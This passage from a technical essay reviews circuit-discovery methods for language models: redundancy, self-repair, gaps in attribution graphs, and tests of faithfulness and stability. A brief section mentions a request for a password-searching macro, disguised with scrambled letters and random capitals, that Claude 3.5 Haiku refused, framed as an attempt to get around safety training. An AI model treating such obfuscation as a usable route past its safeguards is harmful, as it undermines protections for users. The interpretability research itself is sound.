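In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues avoid this search by running a circuit discovery method twice, once in each direction, and comparing the edges it finds. They label an edge AND if it appears only when they patch the clean run, OR if it appears only when they restore values in the patch run, and ADDER if it appears both times. They tested this with ACDC, EAP and learned edge masks on three tasks in GPT-2 small.

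To check the labels, they took pairs of edges of the same type that lead into the same node. They ablated one or both edges and measured, in KL divergence, how much of the node's effect on the output remained.

| Type of edge | Both kept | First ablated | Second ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0 |

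Ablating one OR edge reduces the effect by only 0.01, while ablating both removes all of it. The single effects are small partly by definition, because an edge is labeled OR only if it didn't stand out in the clean run. The joint effect is more informative. Two OR edges together have more than half the effect of a pair of AND edges.

The labels also fit what researchers know about IOI. OR edges mostly come from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads feed the same S-inhibition head. Induction heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the prompt, and S-inhibition heads stop the name movers from copying the repeated name. AND edges tend to come from heads with different functions, as when a name mover needs input from both an S-inhibition head and an induction head.

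This may explain why Gu and colleagues found that EAP dropped S-inhibition heads from small circuits. We'd expect these heads to get low scores if they can stand in for one another, and Chen and colleagues did find several S-inhibition heads connected by OR edges to the same backup name mover. Gu and colleagues attributed the low scores to cooperation, but if the model needed all of these heads at once, each would get a high score in the clean run, like the nodes in a × b.

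The rest of the model is less able to replace a circuit that includes the OR edges. Chen and colleagues removed circuits of 500 edges from GPT-2 small and measured the model's remaining accuracy on IOI. Lower accuracy means that less of the mechanism was left outside the circuit.

| Method | Patching the clean run | Restoring in the patch run | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
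| EAP | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Learned edge masks | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

EAP improves most because plain EAP finds neither edge of a redundant pair, while ACDC and learned masks already find one. Restoring alone does nearly as well as the combination on this test, but its circuits are clearly less faithful when run by themselves because they lack AND edges.

For EAP, combining the directions amounts to adding the gradients from the two runs and multiplying by the change in the source node's output. This gives the same ranking as averaging the two gradients, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested as a simple alternative to EAP-IG. Averaging helps, for example, with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b)), which equals 1 if at least one node is 1, and has slope 0 at the clean values and 1 at the patch values. Plain EAP scores each node 0, but using the average slope of 0.5 gives each node −0.5.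 Integrated gradients also gives −0.5 if both nodes move along the path together. Chen and colleagues tested only plain EAP, and their conclusion that linear methods can't detect OR edges doesn't extend to EAP-IG.

The averaged score is also ambiguous. For a × b, the slope with respect to a is 1 at the clean values and 0 at the patch values, so each node again gets −0.5. An analyst who shades nodes by this score will include both kinds of pair but give them the same colour, and will need the two separate scores to tell which pair is redundant.

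Sorting by direction also has limits. If one of the two circuits is much larger than the other, many additive edges appear only in the larger one and get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues keep the sizes equal. The proportions of the three types also vary with the discovery method, so they don't measure how redundant the model is. Some structures fit none of the labels, such as XOR, where the output is 1 when exactly one of the two nodes is 1. Changing either node alone changes the output in both runs, so the label is ADDER, but changing both does nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify XOR.

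### Backup behaviour

In the max example, both nodes perform the same function at the same time. Alternatively, a second node may take over only after the first is removed. In their study of IOI, Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated the name mover heads, other heads began to copy the name instead. They called these heads "backup name movers".

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they measured how much its output adds directly to the top token's logit, and how much that logit fell when they replaced the output with the same layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large,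 since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

Later layers compensated for the ablation. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which often lower the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. Together, these two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

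These responses can produce the same score but call for different interpretations. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit.

| Later node | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution after ablating the head | Total change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup head | 0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Erasing MLP | −0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |

With the erasing MLP, the head's net contribution is 0.3 because the intact model already cancels the rest, so the ablation score is accurate and the direct contribution overstates the head's effect. With the backup head, the first head supplied the whole 1 on this input, and its score is low only because another head can replace it. An analyst can tell these cases apart by comparing later nodes' contributions before and after the ablation. The 70 percent figure combines both responses. At layer 23 of 32, where a layer's direct effect best predicted the compensation, almost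 all of the response came from the MLPs.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, since their model was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They define it as

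self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M with a sizeable direct effect, Rushing and Nanda saw no clear relation between that effect and the result of ablating the head. An analyst therefore can't correct ablation scores by a fixed percentage.

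Some self-repair happens without any head or MLP taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its size. A head that promotes the right token often writes in the same direction as other nodes, so ablating it shrinks the stream and lowers the factor to S′. The remaining contributions then count for more:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

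Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 percent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such changes in the divisor make up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they advise against treating the number as precise. They recommend holding the divisor fixed during an ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which can change the stream's size the most.

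The rest of the repair is hard to attribute to particular nodes because the neurons responsible differ between prompts. On any one token, a few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, the last MLP has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40 percent of cases the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect. But for a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 percent of tokens. A circuit averaged over many prompts could easily leave out all of these neurons.

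Rushing and Nanda find self-repair less worrying for deciding which nodes belong in a circuit. A few nodes are usually so much more important than the others that they are included even if self-repair hides much of their effect. Shading is more easily distorted, since a node that loses 70 percent of its effect to compensation may stay in the diagram but look much paler than one with no backup.

Layers can also oppose each other without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Changing the strength of the earlier layer's output also changed the correction. A feature's direct contribution at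 one layer can therefore overstate what reaches the output. The researchers found no such pattern in GPT-2, which many tests of circuit methods have used, so those tests may understate the difficulty in newer models.

### Causes of a cause

A node can also be missing because it doesn't change the output, even though it affects an important node. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, which depends on the boulder. But his survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since he would also have lived if it had never moved.

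Suppose node A in a network adds 1 to both B and C, and the output is B − C. Patching A changes B, and patching B changes the output, but patching A doesn't change the output because its effects through B and C cancel. A circuit built by scoring nodes on their effect on the output would include B but not A, so a reader couldn't tell why B was active.

The paper tested this on the circuit that Marks and colleagues had found for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. In that circuit, a layer 3 attention feature that promotes the next item in a sequence has no incoming edges. Rerunning the method with this feature's activation as the metric revealed a chain of earlier features. Some detect particular numbers, later ones detect sequences of numbers, and still later ones detect increasing sequences. Another chain starts with features for commas and leads to features for commas in lists of numbers.

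The experiment shows that useful nodes were missing, but not that their effects on the output cancelled out. The layer 3 feature is only one of many that affect the answer, so the number detectors' effects may have been too small to reach the threshold. In either case, an analyst can find a node's causes by using the node itself as the metric, but doing this for every node would make the diagram unreadable. The new circuit also included features for citations in square brackets, which probably reflect the dataset's texts more than how the model counts.

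### What attribution graphs omit

Influence in an attribution graph handles redundancy better than patching does, because it measures how much of a target's input each source supplies on the prompt, not what would happen without that source. If two features each supply half the input of a third, both count as influential, even if either alone would have been enough. But influence is computed only along the edges in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues' method of building the graph excludes some important ones.

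#### Attention patterns

The replacement model keeps the attention weights fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give this example:

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An induction head would find this answer by attending to a token that followed an earlier "Aunt". The graph has edges from features for the token "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the output. It doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally", so it misses the role of "Aunt".

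We can see the size of the omission by calculating an attention weight. A head first gives each earlier token a score, which depends on products of features at the current token with features at the earlier one. Suppose a feature for "the current token is Aunt" has an activation of 4, a feature on "Sally" for "the previous token was Aunt" has an activation of 3, and their product has a weight of 0.5. The score for "Sally" is then 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6. If ten other tokens each score 1, softmax gives "Sally" a weight of

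e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10e¹) ≈ 0.94

Removing either feature lowers the attention score to 0 and the attention weight to about 0.04. The score behaves like the product of the two features, so the head can't find the answer without both. Freezing attention at 0.94 leaves this effect out of both features' importance scores.

An attribution graph can omit much of the model's reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues give a model a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph for the answer "B", the main source is a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)", and the step where the model recognises 1945 as the right year is missing. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They suspect that the features direct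 attention to the right option, but they describe much of that account as conjecture.

They propose to fill the gap by attributing each attention score to pairs of features, as in the calculation above. One obstacle is the number of pairs. Their largest transcoder for Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so one head's score between two tokens could involve about 235 × 235 ≈ 55,000 pairs. Another obstacle is that several heads may share a behaviour, so explaining each head separately could be misleading. They suggest training a sparse replacement for the attention layers, similar to the transcoders that replace MLPs, to make the pairs easier to handle.

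Methods that run the original model don't freeze attention, so an analyst can test whether the first "Aunt" matters by changing it to "Uncle" and checking whether "Sally" becomes less likely.

#### Suppressed features

An attribution graph normally includes only features that are active on the prompt, but a model's answer may also depend on a feature being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Haiku, features for well-known people and familiar questions suppress "can't answer" features. The model confidently answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because its "can't answer" features are off.

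Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets +5 from general features of the question and −8 from a feature for Michael Jordan. Its pre-activation is −3, so it is inactive and the graph leaves it out, along with the −8 edge. The Michael Jordan feature's influence score therefore doesn't include its role in preventing a refusal, and may be low even though removing the feature would switch on the "can't answer" feature.

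Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. An analyst who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph. Without a specific feature in mind, the search is harder because tens of millions of the transcoder's features are inactive on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on.

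A sparse feature circuit can include a feature that is inactive on the clean input if the patch input is well chosen. With Michael Batkin as the patch input, the "can't answer" feature changes from 0 to 5, and patching in that value would push the model towards declining to answer. If the analyst instead scores single inputs by setting features to zero, this feature gets a score of zero because it is already at zero. Even with a patch input, the feature may appear without incoming edges. The gradient of an inactive feature with respect to its inputs is zero, so edge scores into it are zero when computed at the clean input.

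#### Error nodes

On some prompts, error nodes carry most of the relevant information. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled letters and random capitals to ask Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords, and the model refused. The graph contains features related to refusal at the start of the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so readers cannot trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

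Error nodes can also make earlier nodes look pale. If the model recognises a scrambled "passwords" in a way the transcoder doesn't capture, the path from that token to the refusal breaks at an error node. The token then looks unimportant because the influence that should have reached it stays with the error node. A dark error node at a token position is a good reason to doubt that the pale nodes before it are unimportant. Replacing the word and rerunning the original model shows whether the refusal depends on it, but not how.

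Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised by the failure, because the prompt looks so unlike the transcoder's training data. But unusual prompts are often the ones people most want to explain, including attempts to get around a model's safety training.

#### Features that are too narrow

Transcoders can also divide one concept among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a general "say during" feature would be. They found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. If five features with an influence of 0.04 each replace one with an influence of 0.2, a diagram may show five pale nodes or omit them all.

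In a related problem called feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases that have their own specific features. A feature for American cities might be active for every American city except New York and Los Angeles, because those have their own features. On a prompt about New York, the general feature would be missing from the graph even if the model were using the fact that New York is an American city.

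## Checking that the circuit is faithful and stable

Because pale and missing nodes can matter, an analyst has to test a circuit as a whole before using it to explain anything. It makes sense to run the easiest tests first, since a circuit that fails them is rarely worth testing further.

### Held-out prompts and the complement

A circuit should work on prompts that the analyst didn't use to find it. If its faithfulness is 0.9 on the original prompts and 0.4 on new ones, many of its nodes probably respond to particular words in the original set. Marks and colleagues used held-out prompts for this reason. They found that fewer than 100 feature and error nodes explained more of the agreement behaviour on those prompts than around 1,500 neurons did.

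This comparison makes the feature circuits look better than they should. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fair to count an error node and a neuron as one node each, since an error node is a vector with 512 coordinates and a neuron is a single number. They also started measuring at layer 2. Hanna and Mueller say this procedure implicitly includes the early layers in the circuit, whether or not their nodes passed the threshold. Pythia-70M has only six layers, so a large part of the model helps the circuit without adding to its size. In their own Pythia circuits, Hanna and Mueller automatically included only the embedding and the layer 0 features, which is a harder test.

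Error nodes need a separate check, which is to measure the circuit's faithfulness without them. If faithfulness collapses, the labelled features don't explain the behaviour by themselves. Marks and colleagues found that even large circuits couldn't fully restore the model's performance without the residual stream's error nodes. Removing only the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

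In the complement test, the analyst instead ablates the circuit, leaves everything else intact and calculates the same ratio, which should be near 0. Suppose the output depends on two nodes, a and b, which are both 1 on the clean input and 0 when ablated, and the analyst's circuit contains only a.

| Output | Faithfulness of the circuit | Faithfulness of the complement | What the circuit lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
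| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | a backup that works without a |
| a + b | 0.5 | 0.5 | half of the mechanism |
| a × b | 0 | 0 | a node that a can't work without |

An analyst who measured only faithfulness would accept the circuit for max(a, b), and one who ran only the complement test would accept the circuit for a × b. A circuit with both nodes gets the ideal scores in all three cases, 1 for faithfulness and 0 on the complement test.

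Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance by ablating a few feature nodes, even with every error node left in place. When they ablated neurons instead, it took hundreds to have the same effect. The error nodes therefore can't perform the task without the features, although the features also depend heavily on the residual stream's error nodes. If the relative-clause circuit follows this pattern, its faithfulness of 0.21 puts it closest to the a × b case. That would mean the model needs the circuit's nodes, but those nodes depend on others that the diagram omits.

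An analyst should also repeat both measurements at several thresholds. As Hanna and Mueller lowered the threshold, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and with reversals. A value near 1 at a single threshold can therefore be a coincidence, because the curve may only be crossing 1 there.

### How the ablation changes the result

A faithfulness figure also depends on how the analyst ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices:

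- the size of the nodes, from whole layers to single features
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to corrupt the clean run or restore the corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or its complement

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination. They then retested three published circuits.

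Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87 percent of the model's logit difference. They specified the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating the heads outside it, which leaves a larger circuit intact. If the specified circuit contains the edges A → B and B → C, for example, the edge A → C also keeps working, because neither A nor C is ablated. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the circuit recovered close to 150 percent on average, so it separated the two names much more strongly than the full model does.

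The 87 percent also depends on the number and choice of prompts. Mean ablation requires a set of prompts to average over, and the circuit's score rose with the size of this set. To reproduce the published figure, Miller and colleagues had to average over only about four prompts. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while an average over many just removes the information. The circuit also scored consistently higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first.

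Another detail is how to average the results. Take two prompts with these logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100 percent. Averaging the two ratios gives 150 percent. Neither figure shows that the circuit's result differed from the model's on both prompts. In the IOI experiment, some ratios exceeded 10,000 percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name. A plot of the results for each prompt would show such differences.

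The other two circuits were just as sensitive. The docstring circuit chose the right argument name on 58 percent of prompts when its discoverers ablated the other heads, compared with 56 percent for the full model. Its accuracy fell sharply when Miller and colleagues kept its parts only at the token positions the circuit specifies. In the version of the test that ablates edges, accuracy was much higher when they replaced activations with means than with values from other prompts.

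The third circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. It worked when the rest of the model was mean-ablated, but its accuracy dropped to zero when Miller and colleagues used values from other prompts instead. Mean values remove the information about the athlete, so a fully ablated model guesses and is right 33 percent of the time. Values from a prompt about another athlete push the model towards a particular wrong sport, so a fully ablated model is never right. Ablating the circuit destroyed the model's performance with either kind of replacement value. This supports the original researchers' claim about where the model recalls the fact, even though the circuit's faithfulness depends on the ablation method.

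An analyst should test a circuit of edges by ablating edges, and a circuit with specified token positions by ablating everything at the other positions. But the right replacement value depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a faithful circuit has to include the mechanism that computes it. A mean over IOI-style prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to include the mechanism for selecting between the names.

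Defining the correct circuit with one kind of ablation and searching for it with another can make a good search method look bad. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other algorithms on compiled models. They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched with values from other inputs and performed fairly poorly. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement value for the definition and the search, and made all three algorithms ablate edges, each recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

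### Comparison with random circuits

A faithfulness of 0.21 is hard to judge without knowing the faithfulness of 86 random nodes. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) builds random circuits for this kind of comparison by sampling paths from the input to the output until they reach a chosen number of edges, then counts how often the candidate circuit is more faithful. If an analyst draws 100 random circuits, the candidate must beat at least 96 of them for the analyst to conclude with 95 percent confidence that it beats at least 90 percent of all random circuits built this way.

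Shi and colleagues applied this test to four circuits that researchers had found by hand. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. The docstring circuit and an induction circuit were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 percent of the edges. These results show that the circuits are not arbitrary collections of parts, but the test is weak, because a random circuit that lacks one essential edge may fail completely, while a mediocre circuit that includes it can still do fairly well.

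Shi and colleagues also designed three much stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** after the analyst ablates the circuit, the remaining model's performance on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the analyst has added to it.

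Independence is stricter than the complement test. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 3, 4 and 5, and without the circuit they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The complement's faithfulness is close to zero, but its performance still rises and falls with the model's, so some of the relevant information must lie outside the circuit. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit could pass by being slightly better than the model on half of the prompts and far worse on the other half.

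Two circuits in compiled models did well on these tests, as expected. Among the other circuits, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, which researchers have used most often to judge automatic methods, failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's without reducing faithfulness. Redundancy can't easily explain this, because they removed the edges cumulatively, and removing both edges of a redundant pair should have lowered faithfulness.

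Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. Both tests assume that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against this, so a circuit can pass just because the analyst used too few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

They also found a problem with judging a circuit by how much ablating it hurts performance. For IOI and Greater-Than, patching only the circuit moved the model's performance further from normal than patching the entire model did. This is possibly because a fully patched model behaves normally on the patch input, while patching only the circuit combines activations from two inputs in a way that no real prompt would. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. In a complement test, it would typically show up as a faithfulness below 0, which isn't a sign that the circuit is especially complete.

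### Stability when the prompts change

A circuit can pass every test so far and still contain edges that another sample of prompts wouldn't have selected. The analyst can detect this with a bootstrap, which means resampling the prompts with replacement, as Nikankin and colleagues did to find edges with unstable signs, and selecting a new circuit each time. The Jaccard index measures how much two of the resulting circuits overlap:

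Jaccard index = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, the index is 72 / 128 = 0.56.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples for IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets for the same tasks. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

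| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset for the same task | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The Llama circuits were less stable than those in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of 100 edges each must share at least 89 edges to have an index above 0.8.

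Méloux and colleagues conclude from the table that the general mechanism is more stable under rewording than under sampling noise. This is surprising, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. But they left subject-verb agreement out of the paraphrasing experiment. That task had some of the highest circuit errors in their other experiments, so its absence may partly explain the low error in the last row.

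To find the source of the instability, Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small and compared the scores across prompts. An edge's standard deviation was often about half its mean. With EAP scores, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to a quantity that already varies. An average can still be reliable when scores vary this much between prompts. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. So strong edges should stay in the circuit when the prompts are resampled, and most of the edges that enter or leave it are probably near the cutoff.

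The Jaccard index can't confirm this, because it weights every edge equally. Two circuits that share 72 of 100 edges might have the same 70 strong edges and differ almost entirely in the weak ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal such a stable core. An analyst can look for one by recording how often each edge appears across the bootstrap samples. An edge that appears in 98 of 100 circuits deserves more trust than one that appears in 55, and a diagram could show this with solid and dashed lines, with shading still showing the score.

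Instability can also mean that the prompts require different mechanisms. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) split addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. Sun scored all of Gemma-2-2B's roughly 79,000 edges for each group, without selecting circuits, and calculated the rank correlation between groups. Linking groups whose correlation was at least 0.6 produced about five clusters, such as problems with operands of equal length and problems with a longer first operand.

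The model's accuracy varied in a similar way. It was higher when the first operand was longer, and reversing the operands changed it by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. A single circuit for "addition" would average over these differences. But the number of clusters depends heavily on the correlation cutoff, since a cutoff of 0.4 puts all 64 groups into one cluster. The correlation also includes every edge, and most edges hardly matter. Comparing two samples from the same group would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

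### Stability when the settings change

An analyst should also repeat the search with other reasonable settings. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and replacement value on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit of the seven. On Greater-Than, one combination found a 10-edge circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.086 to the 28-edge median circuit, so the two shared three edges. On IOI, a 9-edge circuit shared only one edge with the 6-edge median circuit. The circuits were much closer to the median on subject-verb agreement, where the index never fell below 0.53.

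These circuits are tiny, and most of them don't reproduce the model's answers. All seven IOI circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Methods that miss the faithful circuit may do so in different ways, so their disagreement doesn't show that faithful circuits would differ as much. The Greater-Than result is more troubling, because six of the seven circuits, including the two just compared, had errors of only about 20 percent. Two circuits with little in common can evidently match the model about equally often, and a diagram of one wouldn't show that the other exists.

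The strength of the corruption can also change the circuit. Méloux and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small when they made patch inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between the circuits varied most at an amplitude of around 0.2. Anyone who uses noise should therefore try several amplitudes, although replacing tokens instead avoids the problem.

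Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to remove the dependence on patch inputs. For each of 100 prompts they write five paraphrases, calculate the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the five, which should mostly cancel details that vary between paraphrases. They then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the 100 averaged gradients, separately for the attention heads and the MLP of each layer, and keep enough directions to account for 95 percent of the gradients' squared size. A head gets a high score if its weights contribute a lot to these directions and if the gradients in its layer point the same way across prompts.

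On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the resulting rankings were about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. For IOI, the ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, as do EAP-IG's top ten. The main experiments measure how much of the behaviour the top heads account for, but not whether two sets of paraphrases produce the same ranking. The paper also describes its evaluation in one place as corrupting the clean run and in another as restoring the corrupted run, so it is unclear whether the results show that the heads are necessary or that they are sufficient. The scores have no sign, so they can't separate helpful heads from harmful ones.

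### The randomised-model control

A more basic question is whether a diagram reflects anything the model has learned. The first systematic tests of this used saliency maps, which shade an image's pixels by their importance to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels until the classifiers had memorised more than 95 percent of the training set, then compared their maps with those of normally trained classifiers. A map that describes what the classifier learned should change substantially in both tests.

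Plain gradients passed the test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without a trained model. They had looked convincing because they traced the object in the picture.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, which matters for circuits. The maps still looked like the original after several layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the maps kept their appearance because such methods multiply a gradient by the input, and the input's structure dominates the product.

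Attribution patching has the same form, but uses the change in a node's activation instead of the input. If one node's activation changes by 10 between the clean and patch inputs and another's changes by 0.1, the first will get the larger absolute score unless its gradient is at least 100 times smaller. In a model with random weights after those nodes, the first would usually look more important, although the sign of its score would be arbitrary. An analyst who runs this control should compare signed scores as well as absolute ones, because a diagram shaded only by size could look like a real circuit even when the signs were random.

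*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that a good method can fail a check because of the data used. If each picture contains a single object on a plain background, maps for almost any model may highlight that object. The paper instead used pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random model. A control for circuits likewise needs a task on which a trained model and a random model should rely on different nodes.

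*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies the control to features. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature from example texts, then tested whether a language model could use the description to tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones.

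The descriptions often worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, so the result applies less to the features of Marks and colleagues than to those in larger models. In a further control, each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, and scores dropped to near chance. This suggests that a random transformer preserves enough information about its input tokens to produce features that are easy to describe.

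Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with a simpler measure, the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens. This entropy is 0 if the feature is active on only one token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, it rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In random models, it tended to stay low because many features responded to just one or a few tokens. A clear label on a node is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the feature, particularly if the label names a single word. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, also compares SAEs with random baselines.

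These studies test features one at a time. To apply the control to a whole circuit, an analyst can randomise the model's weights, score the same nodes on the same prompts, and correlate the new scores with the original ones. Faithfulness can't be used for this comparison because a random model gives the two answers similar probabilities, so the denominator of the ratio is close to zero. The comparison is easiest for attention heads and MLPs, which exist in both models. For feature circuits, the original SAE won't fit the random model's activations, and a newly trained one will have different features, so the analyst can compare only overall properties, such as how the scores are distributed across layers.

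## Moving from important nodes to an explanation of the decision

Suppose a circuit has passed the tests for faithfulness and stability. The prompt was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin", and the diagram has a dark node labelled "Texas". A reader is likely to draw three conclusions from it:

- Changing the node would change how strongly the model prefers "Austin".
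- The node represents Texas.
- The model answered "Austin" because it first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

The shading is evidence only that the node affects the output, which activation patching can confirm. The label needs separate evidence that the node is active on text about Texas and inactive on text about similar things, such as other states. To support the claim about the decision, the analyst also has to test the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The model might associate Dallas directly with Austin, while the Texas node makes every Texan city a little more likely.

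The same gap exists in medicine. *Signal or noise?*, a study of attribution methods for electrocardiograms, points out that a T-wave (one part of the heartbeat's trace) could be highlighted because of its height, its shape or an interval that ends with it.

### Labels from example texts

Analysts usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Addition is a rare case where they can check these labels by running every problem in a fixed range. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with one number on each axis. The grids revealed numerous mistakes in the labels the researchers had based on example texts alone.

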